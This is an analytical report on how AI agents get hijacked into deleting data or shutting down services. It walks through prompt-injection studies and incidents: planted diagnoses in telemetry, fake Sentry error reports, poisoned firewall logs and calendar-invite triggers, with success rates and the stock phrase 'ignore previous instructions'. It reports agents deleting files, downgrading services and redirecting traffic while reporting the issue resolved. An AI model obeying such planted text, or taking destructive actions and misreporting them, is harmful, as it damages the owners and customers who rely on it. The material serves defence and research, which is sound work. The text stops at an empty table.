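Agents can delete files too quickly for anyone to step in. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent removed 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Unless the agent needs confirmation before the call runs, the owner has to rely on safeguards set up beforehand.

The location of the backups matters most. Crane says a copy on the same volume protects against almost none of the events people keep backups for, and Railway's own documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. A copy elsewhere is much safer if it is recent. PocketOS's three-month-old backup survived the deletion but lacked every booking made since January. In October 2026 an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased the finished edit of a television series, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes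 TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. According to the report, the show cannot air, so its makers apparently had no usable copy.

Storing a backup in a different place does not protect it if the same credential can delete both copies. The publisher's cloud role in the MarkItDown example could erase the manuscripts and their backups, wherever Amazon stored them. A backup is safer under a separate account whose password or token never appears on a machine that an agent uses. This separation matters even more against an attacker than against an accident, because someone who wanted to extort money would look for the backups first, whereas the PocketOS agent deleted them as a side effect.

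A delay gives the owner time to notice a deletion. PocketOS noticed within minutes, so 48 hours would have been enough. A small company whose database was deleted on a Friday evening might not find out until Monday, after the 48 hours had passed. Whoever requests the deletion must also be unable to bypass the delay. If the agent's token can shorten the waiting period or empty the recycle bin, a hijacked agent can do that too.

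Railway's delay would not have helped against the attacks on PostgreSQL because it applies to volumes, not tables. The database program carries out a command to drop a table immediately and doesn't keep the table for recovery. Encrypting a column deletes nothing, so the table remains in place and the next nightly backup copies the unreadable addresses. The owner then needs a backup from before the attack and a record of what changed afterwards.

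PostgreSQL keeps such a record, the write-ahead log. It stores changes to the data, not the SQL statements that caused them, so TrendAI is wrong to say that it holds every statement word for word. TrendAI's suggestion to search the log for the attacker's passphrase could still work in this case, because the planted ticket was itself data and may have left the passphrase there. Restoring an earlier backup and replaying the log up to just before the encryption is more dependable. TrendAI notes that managed services such as Amazon's and Google's typically keep the log for several days. On a server that a company runs itself, PostgreSQL does not archive the log by default and may overwrite it within minutes or hours if the database is busy, so the owner has to turn archiving on beforehand.

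## Shutting down services and devices through operations agents

An attacker can do lasting harm to a company without destroying any data. PocketOS eventually recovered its database, but by then the car-rental firms had spent a weekend without their bookings. They would have had just as much trouble on Saturday morning if the agent had only switched the database off.

Operations agents, which diagnose faults in a company's software and propose or carry out repairs, are the agents best placed to cause such an outage. Vendors call this use of AI AIOps (AI for IT operations). An operations agent may need to restart services, change their settings and install other versions. It decides what to repair mainly from telemetry, which consists of logs, performance measurements and traces (records of a request's path through the system). Outsiders can write to some of this telemetry.

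Researchers carried out all the attacks below, mostly on test systems, although the security company Tenet also got agents at real organisations to run its code. At least once, a real attacker has tried to shut down virtual machines through an agent, by planting instructions in Amazon Q. The attempt failed, and the instructions did not arrive through telemetry.

### How a failed request becomes a diagnosis

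When a request to a website fails, the site usually logs part of what the visitor sent, such as the address of a missing page or a user name that does not exist. Engineers need these details to find the fault. A stranger can therefore put a sentence into the log by requesting a page with that sentence as its name.

In a hypothetical case, the small publisher now sells books through an online shop that an operations agent looks after. A stranger requests hundreds of pages that do not exist. In the text of the requests, the stranger blames the errors on the latest version of the payment service and recommends going back to an older one. The errors set off an alert, and the agent reads the logs. The stranger's explanation fits the errors, so the agent installs the older version, which has a known security hole, even though nothing was wrong with the payment service. If the stranger had recommended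 switching the service off until Monday, an agent that believed the advice would have stopped the shop from taking payments all weekend.

The planted text offers the agent a plausible diagnosis with a harmful remedy, rather than telling it to abandon its task. An engineer in a hurry might believe it too. The attacker supplies both the cause and the fix that the agent is trying to find. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls this "adversarial reward-hacking".

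### The "AI Oops" experiments

The attacker in this study has no special access and knows nothing about the company's internal systems or the model its agent uses. The attack requires only that the company have an operations agent, a public website or similar interface, and telemetry that includes something visitors send.

The researchers automated the attack with a program called AIOpsDoom. It explores the public site to find places that accept input, then sends faulty requests with the planted text in every field it can safely change. On one test site, 120 requests produced 29 telemetry records containing the text. The same requests can cause the errors that the text is written to explain, which sets off the alert that starts the agent.

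The test applications were a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site, all from AIOpsLab, a benchmark for operations agents. The researchers tested two agent designs, each with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They tried to get the agents to add a malicious source of software, downgrade a service to a vulnerable version or weaken a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the agents chose the attacker's remedy in 90% of the 180 trials.

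Downgrades succeeded most often, at 93%, probably because they look most like an ordinary repair. The hotel site was the hardest target, at 82%, because the attacker could write only to records of web addresses, where the encoding garbled the text. The attacks succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96% against GPT-4o.

The wording made a large difference. Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten standard prompt injections, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, on the setup that was easiest to attack. None worked, and the agent identified the telemetry as malicious in just over half of these runs.

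The 90% figure measures harmful proposals, not damage to systems. A separate model judged whether the agent's remedy matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand. If engineers carry out the repairs, one of them would still have to accept the proposal. But the agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the planted text had not mentioned, and added it to its report. An engineer could easily take this detail as a sign of careful work.

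The study did not test remedies that shut down or delete a service, so it does not show how often an agent would do either. The result for downgrades suggests that an attacker could fairly easily get an agent to restart a service or shut it down temporarily, since engineers routinely do both. Deleting a service is a much more unusual response to a burst of errors, and a model might be more likely to reject it.

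The success rate is also out of date as a guide to current agents, because GPT-4.1, the newer of the two models, dates from April 2025. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean of 19.6% across 19 models, though for different tasks and attacks.

### Hiding what visitors wrote

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes visitors' text from telemetry before the agent reads it. During setup, it sends a harmless marker through every input it can find and looks for the marker in the telemetry. For each kind of record containing the marker, it creates a template that separates visitors' text from the application's own.

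When the agent later requests a log, AIOpsShield replaces the visitor's text with a placeholder. If someone entered a long false diagnosis as the user name in a failed login, the agent sees only a failed login by "User#12". The same text always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still see that one user name caused forty errors. Engineers can read the original log.

The researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, and none succeeded. To check whether the defence made the agent less useful, they ran it three times on each of 12 tasks involving real faults. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it, a negligible difference.

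This is a promising result, but the test favoured the defence. To find the fields it has to mask, AIOpsShield uses the same crawling and request-sending software that AIOpsDoom uses to attack them, so an attack that relies on this software is unlikely to reach a field that the setup missed. Pasquini and colleagues reply that defenders have the advantage because they can read the application's source code and add any missing inputs. That is true at setup, but a new feature can add a new log message, so a company would have to repeat the process whenever its software changed.

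The method also assumes that text from visitors is of little use for finding faults. That is reasonable for the address of a missing page, but less so when an agent starts work from support tickets, because it reads them for the customer's description of the problem.

### Commands planted in cloud logs

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested newer models with a more direct attack, in which a log entry presents a specific command as the fix. The benchmark has 32 attack samples and 10 harmless ones, stored in real AWS services in formats such as application logs and the output of automated builds. The agent could read the samples and issue commands, but the test software intercepted every command before it ran. Eight models faced each attack sample five times, for 160 trials per model.

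| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command after reading a harmless sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
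| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command, but the attacks still seem to have affected it, because it issued some other dangerous command in about a fifth of the attack trials and in none of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands no more often under attack than without one, so only the 8.8% is clear evidence that the attacks worked. These comparisons are rough because the harmless samples describe different incidents and were used in only 50 trials.

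Llama's result on the harmless samples is also worrying because some of those samples are reports of incidents that engineers had already resolved, including the steps they took. An agent that repeats these steps could restart or stop a healthy service even without an attacker.

Models could also recognise an attack and still do harm. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the planted text in 128 of its 160 trials, yet it issued a dangerous command in 25. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a suspicious web address in one planted command, removed the address and issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting on a production system.

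Shah got much better results by telling the agents to report their findings and not carry out any fixes. Seven of the eight models then issued the planted command in less than 2% of trials, although Llama still did so in 30%. However, agents given this instruction no longer repair anything.

Filters that scan incoming text for prompt injection caught few attacks in either study. In Shah's tests, Google's filter missed all 32 attack samples and Microsoft's caught one, though both recognised the same text when it was not in a log. Pasquini and colleagues found that Microsoft's filter and one from Meta missed every planted diagnosis, while an academic detector caught 15%. Shah reported the problem to Google, which replied that its reward programme did not cover such bypasses.

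Like the earlier study, LogJack did not specifically test shutdowns. Its planted commands expanded permissions, stole data, changed settings, created resources or ran an attacker's code. Six of the eight models issued at least one command to run an attacker's code, which on a real system could have let the attacker stop services directly.

### Error reports that anyone can send

In June 2026 Tenet showed that a similar attack worked on coding agents outside the laboratory. The agents read error reports from Sentry, a service developers use to track software faults. Many of these reports come from website visitors' browsers, so the site's code contains a public key, called a DSN, that lets anyone send reports to Sentry but not read them.

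Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how an attacker can copy this key and submit a fake error. Tenet formatted the error text so that part of it looked like Sentry's own advice for fixing it. When a developer asked an agent such as Claude Code or Cursor to fix outstanding errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's tool server and ran the recommended code with the developer's permissions.

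Tenet found 2,388 organisations with usable keys. It tested the attack against more than 100 organisations and succeeded 85% of the time, according to The Hacker News (2026). Tenet itself reports that more than 100 agents acted on the planted errors. The two figures are hard to combine without knowing how many errors Tenet sent and how many agents read, so the 85% is not directly comparable with LogJack's rates.

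CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* describes the tests as "successfully compromising several Fortune 500 companies". The tests are stronger evidence than a simulation because agents at real companies ran the researchers' code. They show that the companies were vulnerable, but not that criminals had used the method against them.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports that some agents ran the code even though they had been instructed to ignore untrusted data. An agent can ignore such data only if it recognises it as untrusted, and Tenet had disguised the planted text as Sentry's advice. Shah's written instructions succeeded, but they told the agents not to carry out any fixes, which the agents could obey without judging where a piece of text came from.

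Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix the cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It only added a filter for one specific string. The cause is hard to fix because Sentry has to accept reports from browsers it does not control. Masking visitors' text, as AIOpsShield does, would not help much, since an outsider can write almost the whole report and hiding it would leave the agent with nothing to investigate. Sentry's tool server could still make it harder to pass off a visitor's text as Sentry's own guidance.

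Tenet followed this in August 2026 with attacks it called Ghostjacking, which PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes as controlled laboratory tests. One of them used Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* explains that Cloudflare's firewall correctly blocked the attacker's request and then copied its text into a log. When an analyst asked Claude Code to review the event, the agent changed the settings that direct visitors to the company's website, sending them to the attacker's domain instead. It then reported the issue as resolved. The attack worked nine times out of ten.

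This test comes the closest of these to a shutdown. The company's servers keep running, but its customers can no longer reach them, and the agent's report gives the analyst a reason to stop investigating.

Tenet also used one AI session to write planted text for another. Each refusal revealed something about the wording the target would accept, and the target eventually carried out the attack. Benchmarks with fixed samples, including LogJack, do not measure attacks that adapt to refusals.

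### Reading, restarting and deleting in a cluster

How much an agent can stop depends on its permissions. Many companies run their services on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across a group of computers called a cluster. A pod is a running copy of a program, together with anything that has to run beside it. A deployment specifies which version of the program and how many pods to run. If a pod disappears, Kubernetes starts another to match the deployment.

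An administrator grants permissions in Kubernetes by pairing an action with a type of object. For an operations agent, these pairs matter most:

| Permission | Ordinary use | What a planted remedy could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Get, list and watch pods and deployments; get pod logs | Diagnose a fault | Expose private data in the logs, but not change the service |
| Delete pods | Restart a service, because Kubernetes replaces the deleted pods | Interrupt the service for as long as the agent keeps deleting pods |
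| Patch deployments | Restart a service in an orderly way, or update it | Set the number of pods to zero, or install an older version |
| Delete deployments | Remove a service that is no longer needed | Remove a service that customers are using |

It is easy to give an operations agent read-only access, but much harder to let it restart a service without also letting it stop one. The usual restart command makes a small change to the deployment, and Kubernetes permissions do not distinguish between the parts of a deployment. An agent that can make that change can therefore also shut the service down by reducing the number of pods to zero, even without permission to delete the deployment.

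Stopping a service this way is easy to reverse, because the deployment still exists and an engineer can restore the old number of pods. After a deletion, someone has to create the deployment again, which may take only minutes if the company keeps its configuration files elsewhere. But deleting storage attached to the service may destroy the data in it.

A company can avoid the problem by giving the agent a tool that restarts a service and accepts only the service's name. The tool server would hold the broader permission, but the agent could not use it to install another version or set the number of pods. Limiting the number of calls would keep the agent from restarting the same service repeatedly. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a cloud engineering system that similarly restricts what agents can do and how often they can retry. Every test run ended in a verified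 deployment or a logged failure.

A narrow tool is safe only if the server that runs it is secure. A flaw in kubectl-mcp-server, which lets an assistant control Kubernetes clusters through the kubectl command-line program, could let an outsider bypass a tool's limits. PolicyLayer's *Kubectl MCP Server Drive-By RCE* explains that the server accepted web requests on the owner's computer without a login and passed their contents to the system's command interpreter. If the owner visited a malicious website while the server was running, the site could make the browser send the server a request that ran commands on the computer.

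The attacker did not need to hijack a model. SentinelOne warns that they could then run any kubectl command against the connected clusters or copy the clusters' credentials. If those credentials allowed their owner to delete every deployment, the attacker could do so too, however carefully the developer had limited the model's tools. The server should have verified who was sending the request and passed the values to kubectl as separate arguments, not as text for the interpreter. Passing separate arguments would still leave a risk of argument injection, as in the Git server.

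OX Security's *New MCP Security Flaws* says its researchers contacted the maintainers on 9 November 2025 and heard on 28 January 2026 that the maintainers had patched the flaw, CVE-2025-65719. OX lists versions above 1.2.0 as affected, but Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-65719* (2026) lists versions up to 1.2.0, which makes more sense for a flaw that a later release fixed. Exploit Intel's record also includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which found no exploitation.

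The flaw's severity score of 9.8 is slightly too high. It is calculated as if the attack required nothing from the user, but according to the official description, the user has to interact with a crafted page. Correcting the user-interaction value in the formula gives 8.8. Either score justifies updating at once for someone whose assistant manages a production cluster.

### From a calendar invitation to household equipment

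Agents can also switch off physical equipment. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) tested this with Google's Gemini assistant, which can read a user's calendar and operate smart-home devices. The researchers sent calendar invitations with instructions in the titles. When the user later asked Gemini about their appointments, it read these titles along with the others.

Some of the attacks instructed Gemini to wait until the user wrote something ordinary, such as "thanks", before operating a device. Because the action then followed a message from the user, it was harder for safeguards to connect it to the stranger's text. The researchers used this method to switch off lights, open window shutters and turn on a boiler in a home they had set up for the tests.

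As with Amazon Q, the tools worked as designed. The rule David C recommends would have removed Gemini's access to the devices once it read an invitation from someone who had no right to operate them.

The researchers told Google about the attacks before publishing them, and Google added safeguards, including detection of suspicious instructions and user confirmation for sensitive actions. Confirmation should work better here than for a developer approving dozens of commands in a row, because someone who has just thanked an assistant for reading out their appointments will probably notice a question about the boiler. It works less well if the household has set up the assistant to run devices without asking. Unlike deleted files, the effects of running a boiler in an empty house cannot be undone from a recycle bin or a backup.

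## How common the flaws are and how often agents are hijacked

Researchers chose the targets of most of these attacks, so a high success rate in a demonstration does not measure the risk to an ordinary owner. That risk depends on how many tool servers have flaws, how often agents obey planted text and how much of that text outsiders have planted. Published figures for the share of servers with flaws are especially hard to use because they range from about 4% to 86%.

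### Tests on live servers

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested tool servers running on the public internet in July 2026. Padilla searched eleven sources for servers, including software libraries, directories of MCP servers and services that scan the internet. Padilla then sent each address the protocol's opening message, and 640 different servers gave a valid reply over four scans. Test software then sent 414 of them mild versions of known attacks, such as a file path leading outside the permitted folder. After checking the results by hand, Padilla filed 68 security advisories.

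The study counted 38 servers with command injection, 29 with SSRF, 24 that accepted manipulated resource addresses and 380 with weak authentication. With the six other categories, the counts add up to 655, far more than the 68 that passed a manual check. Some servers appear in several categories, but the gap exists mainly because the counts are the software's own findings, which Padilla asks readers to treat as estimates.

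Dividing 68 by 414 (16%) doesn't give the share of flawed servers, because a server with two flaws can account for two advisories, and an advisory about one software package can cover several servers that run it.

The 380 servers with weak authentication, 92% of those tested, lacked OAuth, a standard way to give a program limited access to an account. Some of them still required a fixed token or key, so the paper overstates the problem where it calls 92% the rate of "unauthenticated servers". In the scan of 21 July, 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools to callers with no credentials.

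Padilla counted 687 tools that, judging by their names and descriptions, run operating system commands without requiring a login. A stranger who can call such a tool can delete whatever the server's account can delete, without needing a flawed parameter or a hijacked agent. One server may offer several of these tools, so the number of servers is more informative. In the 21 July scan, 41 of the 464 servers (9%) offered at least one.

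To test for SSRF without taking anyone's credentials, the software instructed tools that accept web addresses to fetch the address of a cloud metadata service. It counted SSRF as confirmed if the reply contained metadata or took over five seconds longer than the same tool's reply for an address that leads nowhere. In the published example, a document server called epwforge took 11.9 seconds to reply, compared with a baseline of 0.3 seconds.

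The twelve-second delay suggests that epwforge tried to connect to an internal address, which a server with a sound address check would have refused immediately. The missing check is a real flaw, and the fix was a list of permitted domains. Padilla concludes that epwforge could reach the metadata service and that the machine's credentials were therefore accessible. But a metadata service normally answers almost at once, so the delay looks more like a connection that nobody answered. The test therefore does not show whether an attacker would have obtained any credentials.

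The evidence for SQL injection is better. One document-search server returned a much larger reply when the search text included a condition that is always true, so the database must have executed part of the text as a command.

These results may not hold for other servers. The study left 226 of the 640 untested, in some cases because they rejected every probe, which could mean they were better protected. It also excluded servers that run only on the owner's computer, as Anthropic's Git server usually does. The set of servers online also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers found on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later. Only 9 of the 41 with open command tools had disappeared, so the most dangerous servers were more likely than the rest to stay online.

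### Why the figures range from 4% to 86%

BlueRock scanned more than 7,000 servers and estimated that 36.7% of them, or roughly 2,600, may be open to SSRF. Petri says these servers share "unbounded network fetch behavior", meaning that they fetch whatever address they receive. The security company CloudSEK reports the result as 36.7% "vulnerable to SSRF", which is a stronger claim. A server that fetches any address may do little harm on a laptop with no metadata service, or behind strict outbound network rules.

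In Padilla's live tests, the software flagged only 29 of 414 servers (7%) for SSRF. That figure is probably too low, because the test would miss a server that tried the internal address and quickly returned an error. The two surveys also covered different servers, so neither figure can be used to correct the other.

The highest figure comes from software that reads code without running it. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, analysed 222 popular servers written in Python and found at least one weakness in 191 of them (86%). A language model drafted many of the search patterns, and the researchers refined these until they ran without errors, but such patterns can still flag harmless code. Three of the four most common weaknesses were missing or faulty access checks, which matter much less on a server that one person runs locally.

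CloudSEK cites another analysis of this kind, in which 82% of 2,614 servers used file operations "prone to path traversal". A tool that manages files has to use file operations, and it has a flaw only if it fails to check where the path leads.

*Hunt Them All*, a Trend Micro study by Oliveira and Fiser, reports the lowest figure, based on a manual check of flaws found by AI models. An agent running on Google's Gemini searched about 19,000 repositories and reported 17,558 flaws. A second pass with the same model left just over 15,000. The researchers drew a random sample of 2,287, and an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 narrowed it to 438. They reviewed those 438 themselves and confirmed 93, or 4.1% of the sample.

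The 4.1% is a share of suspected flaws, but the article applies it to the 19,000 repositories to get about 770, with a range of 600 to 1,650. It describes these as vulnerable repositories in one place and as vulnerabilities in another. Applying the 4.1% to the 15,000 suspected flaws that the sample came from gives about 610 real ones. One repository can contain several, so these would affect at most 610 repositories, or about 3%. Flaws that the agents missed would raise these figures.

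The reviewers also set aside 56% of the 438 flaws as irrelevant in context, including some that could matter for hijacked agents. In some cases, they reasoned that because the server ran locally, anyone able to call it directly would already be a bigger problem. But an outsider who hijacks an agent can call a local server without any other access to the machine. A reviewer who followed this reasoning could have dismissed the flaws in Anthropic's Git server. Oliveira and Fiser warn that attackers might be able to exploit some of the flaws that were set aside. Counting all of the flaws set aside would raise the 4.1% to about 15%, though many are probably harmless.

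| Survey | What it examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 popular Python repositories | Repositories in which software flagged any weakness | 86% |
| BlueRock | More than 7,000 servers | Servers that may be open to SSRF | 36.7% |
| Padilla | 464 live servers | Servers offering command tools without a login | 9% |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | Servers that automated tests flagged for SSRF | 7% |
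| Oliveira and Fiser | 2,287 suspected flaws | Flaws that people confirmed as exploitable | 4.1% |

Most of the spread comes from how each survey defined a flaw. The 86% includes anything that looks risky in the code, while the 4.1% includes only what a person believed an attacker could use. The choice of servers also affects the rates. Kumar and colleagues examined only repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars, which may contain more code and so more to flag. Trend Micro's 19,000 must include many projects that hardly anyone uses.

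These shares count every server equally, so they are a poor measure of how many owners are exposed. Anthropic's Git server is one repository among thousands, but it had about 53,500 downloads in one month while its flaws were unfixed.

Trend Micro also looked for signs of AI-written code, such as emoji and excessive error handling. It found them in 42.6% of the repositories with confirmed flaws and estimated that at least 20% of all repositories contain AI-written code. This is weak evidence that AI-written servers are less safe, because the 20% is a deliberately cautious minimum and some of the signs are very common, such as unused imports, which appeared in half of all the repositories.

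### Which flaws researchers report

Published advisories show what kinds of flaw researchers find and report, but not how common each kind is. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, searched the CVE list for flaws disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026. They kept 24 of the 119 records they found, because MCP also stands for unrelated things in chip packaging and industrial control.

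Of the 24 flaws in the dataset, 7 are command injection, 5 are path traversal and 4 are remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own code on the machine. These three kinds make up two thirds of the dataset, and most flaws of these kinds can let an attacker change or delete files. He et al. trace 18 of the 24 flaws to insufficient checking of input. Only 11 are in tool servers, while 8 are in client software and 5 are in the kits that developers use to build servers and clients.

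Some of the dataset's labels are too broad. It lists the flaw in the Git server's git_diff tool under command injection and describes it as a way to run shell commands, but the flaw is argument injection, which let a caller overwrite files. The dataset also rates all three Git server flaws as critical, although GitHub scored each of them as medium. With GitHub's scores, the share of flaws rated critical or high would fall from the headline 87.5% to 75%.

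Trend Micro's sample of confirmed flaws has a different mix. SQL injection was the most common type, at 26%, followed by remote code execution at 22.5% and path traversal at 19%. The CVE dataset has no category for SQL injection, possibly because researchers mostly request CVE numbers for well-known projects, whose developers are more likely to use parameterised queries.

The dataset also has no category for SSRF, and Microsoft published the flaw in Azure MCP Server in March 2026, just after the cut-off. The dataset is probably incomplete even for its own period, since CloudSEK counts more than 30 CVEs in January and February 2026. It has only 24 records, so a few additions could change the order of the categories.

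### How often agents obey planted text

A hijacked agent can do damage through a server with no flaws, so owners also need to know how often agents obey planted instructions. INFUSE, a benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, combines 56 attacks with 40 ordinary computer tasks, such as fixing bugs, organising files and setting up software. The agent works inside an isolated container, and its only tool runs whatever command it writes. The planted text is where the agent is likely to look, such as in a README, a configuration file or the output of a command. The researchers collected 26,220 attacked runs across 19 models without any added defence.

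GPT-4o-mini, a language model, read the record of each run and judged whether the planted text had influenced the agent's actions. By this measure, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time, averaged over the models. An automatic check of the same runs looked for concrete traces, such as a changed file or a request to the attacker's address, and gave an average success rate of 15.4%.

When the judge and the automatic check disagreed, the judge had usually reported a compromise that the check did not detect. The researchers read 50 of these disagreements and found that the agent had often begun to follow the planted text without producing the result the attacker wanted. For an owner worried about lost data, the automatic check is therefore a closer measure of the harm. The judge probably missed some compromises too. Human reviewers found 60 runs in which the agent had obeyed, and the judge,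 GPT-4o-mini, had missed 24 of them. But their sample deliberately included many difficult runs, so the judge's error rate across the whole benchmark is likely to be lower.

The judge's rates for individual models range from 3.2% to 41.9%. The average includes old and small models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 3B, so one might expect the newer models to do much better. They do only slightly better by the judge's score and slightly worse by the automatic check. Eight of the 19 models came out in August 2025 or later:

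| Model | Success by model judge | Success by automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 20.2% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 10.4% | 6.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% |
| Average of the eight | 16.4% | 16.3% |

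Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of 3.2% should not count as the best result, because a spending limit cut its runs short. The rate for Gemini 3 Flash Preview comes from only 94 runs. Several of the eight models are small and cheap, and none is a current flagship, so the table is a poor guide to the strongest agents now in use.

GPT-5 shows that a capable model can be easy to hijack. It often followed the planted instructions first, as if they were a required step, and then did the owner's task. It completed the owner's task in 94% of the attacked runs, so an owner who checked only whether the work was finished would usually have noticed nothing wrong.

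The results cover several kinds of attack, not just destructive ones. Of the 56 attacks, 13 tamper with data and 10 damage the system or switch off its safeguards. The other 33 steal data, gain extra permissions or bring in malicious software. Many of the published tampering examples are subtle, such as lowering a version number or approving every proposed change to a project. A model that follows such an instruction might still refuse to delete a customer database.

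Attack success also depended heavily on the task, averaging 52% when agents wrote technical documentation and under 5% when they processed images. The documentation task required a lot of exploring and reading, which gives planted text more chances to appear relevant, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether this was the cause.

The program around the model also affected how often attacks worked. The main results come from Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple research agent. The researchers replayed 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, and only 102 (22%) worked again. These products may well be safer than the research agent, but the replay left out every attack that had failed in Mini-SWE-Agent, and some of those might have worked in Claude Code or Codex CLI.

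### False claims and determined attackers

Planted text can mislead an agent without giving it an order. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, tested attacks that corrupt the task the agent is already doing. In one case, an agent settling a dispute over a damaged item has been told by its owner to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence falsely states that the authorised total is $1,074.99, and the agent, which was going to issue a refund anyway, refunds the wrong amount.

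The benchmark has 90 such cases in office work, software maintenance and online sales. Each case has several attacks aimed at the same wrong outcome, some of them orders and others false claims. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time across five models. False claims about the rules, the available options or the current situation worked better on average than directly stating the result the attacker wanted.

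This matters for agents that delete things. The small publisher's agent might ignore an instruction in a freelancer's document to delete the finished layout. It might be less suspicious of a claim that the layout is an outdated draft, especially if the owner has just asked it to clear out old drafts.

The INFUSE researchers wrote their attacks in advance and did not adapt them to each model's responses, as a real attacker could. In a public competition run by Mateusz Dziemian and others in 2026, attacks succeeded against all 13 models, including leading systems with defences in place. Nguyen and colleagues, who summarise the result, report more than 8,000 successful attacks across 41 scenarios. That total is not a success rate, because it leaves out failed attempts.

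Repeated attempts can make a hijacking likely even when each one rarely succeeds. Suppose each document a stranger sends to the publisher has a 1% chance of hijacking the agent, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 documents succeeds is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The calculation holds only if the attempts are independent, and often they are not. A text that fails to hijack a model once will probably fail again the next day, so sending the same document a hundred times may achieve little. The publisher might also notice the first few attempts and block the sender. But an attacker who changes the wording after each refusal, as Tenet did in its Ghostjacking tests, could need far fewer than 100 attempts.

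### What outsiders have planted on the web

People have planted instructions for AI agents on public web pages, including orders to delete files. Google's threat researchers looked for them in Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. Many of the matches were false alarms, because research papers and security blogs also quote such instructions. SecurityWeek reports that the team used Gemini and human reviewers to filter these out.

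The remaining pages included pranks, attempts to keep agents away, efforts to improve a site's search ranking, helpful guidance for agents and some malicious attacks. Some sites contained commands that would try to delete every file on the user's machine. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google says that it considers this simple kind of attack unlikely to succeed and that it mostly found individual website authors who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks.

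Google also found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is a relative increase, so it does not show how common such cases are.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is more alarmed. It concludes from the company's own detections that attackers are actively using planted instructions in attacks. It lists their aims as including data destruction, denial of service, unauthorised transactions and the theft of sensitive information, and it identifies 22 techniques for constructing the planted text. The two accounts are compatible, since a prankster and a criminal can both publish an order to delete files. But a page containing such an order is evidence of an attempt and does not show that any agent obeyed.

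*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, from the security company Forcepoint, describes ten verified cases, again with data destruction among the aims. Forcepoint found them by searching for stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". This method finds the crudest attacks, which failed in Pasquini and colleagues' tests, but would probably miss a false diagnosis like the ones that succeeded there, or a line claiming that a finished layout is an old draft.

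According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which it takes as a sign of "organized tooling". *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports confirmed injections on thousands of pages, with a few recurring templates accounting for most of the injections. But repetition is weak evidence of organised attackers, because website owners copy text from one another and a joke that spreads this way would leave the same pattern.

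The harm such a page can do depends on the tools available to the agent that reads it. An assistant that can only summarise pages cannot follow an instruction to delete data, but a coding agent that looks up documentation on the web may be able to run the command on its owner's machine.

Scans of the public web also miss most of the places where researchers have planted text in their experiments. Common Crawl does not archive a company's private support tickets, server logs or incoming documents, and Google left social media for a separate study. An attacker who wanted an agent to delete a particular company's database could file a support ticket, so they would have little reason to put the instruction on a public page.

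## Which safeguards would have stopped each case

Agents read text that their owners don't control, such as support tickets, error reports and README files. An owner can change how the model treats this text, which tool calls go through and what the agent's accounts may do. None of these changes would have stopped every attack, because the attackers got in at different points and used different permissions to do harm.

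### The cases compared

| Case | How the outsider got in | Was a tool flawed? | Which permission did the damage | Could the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
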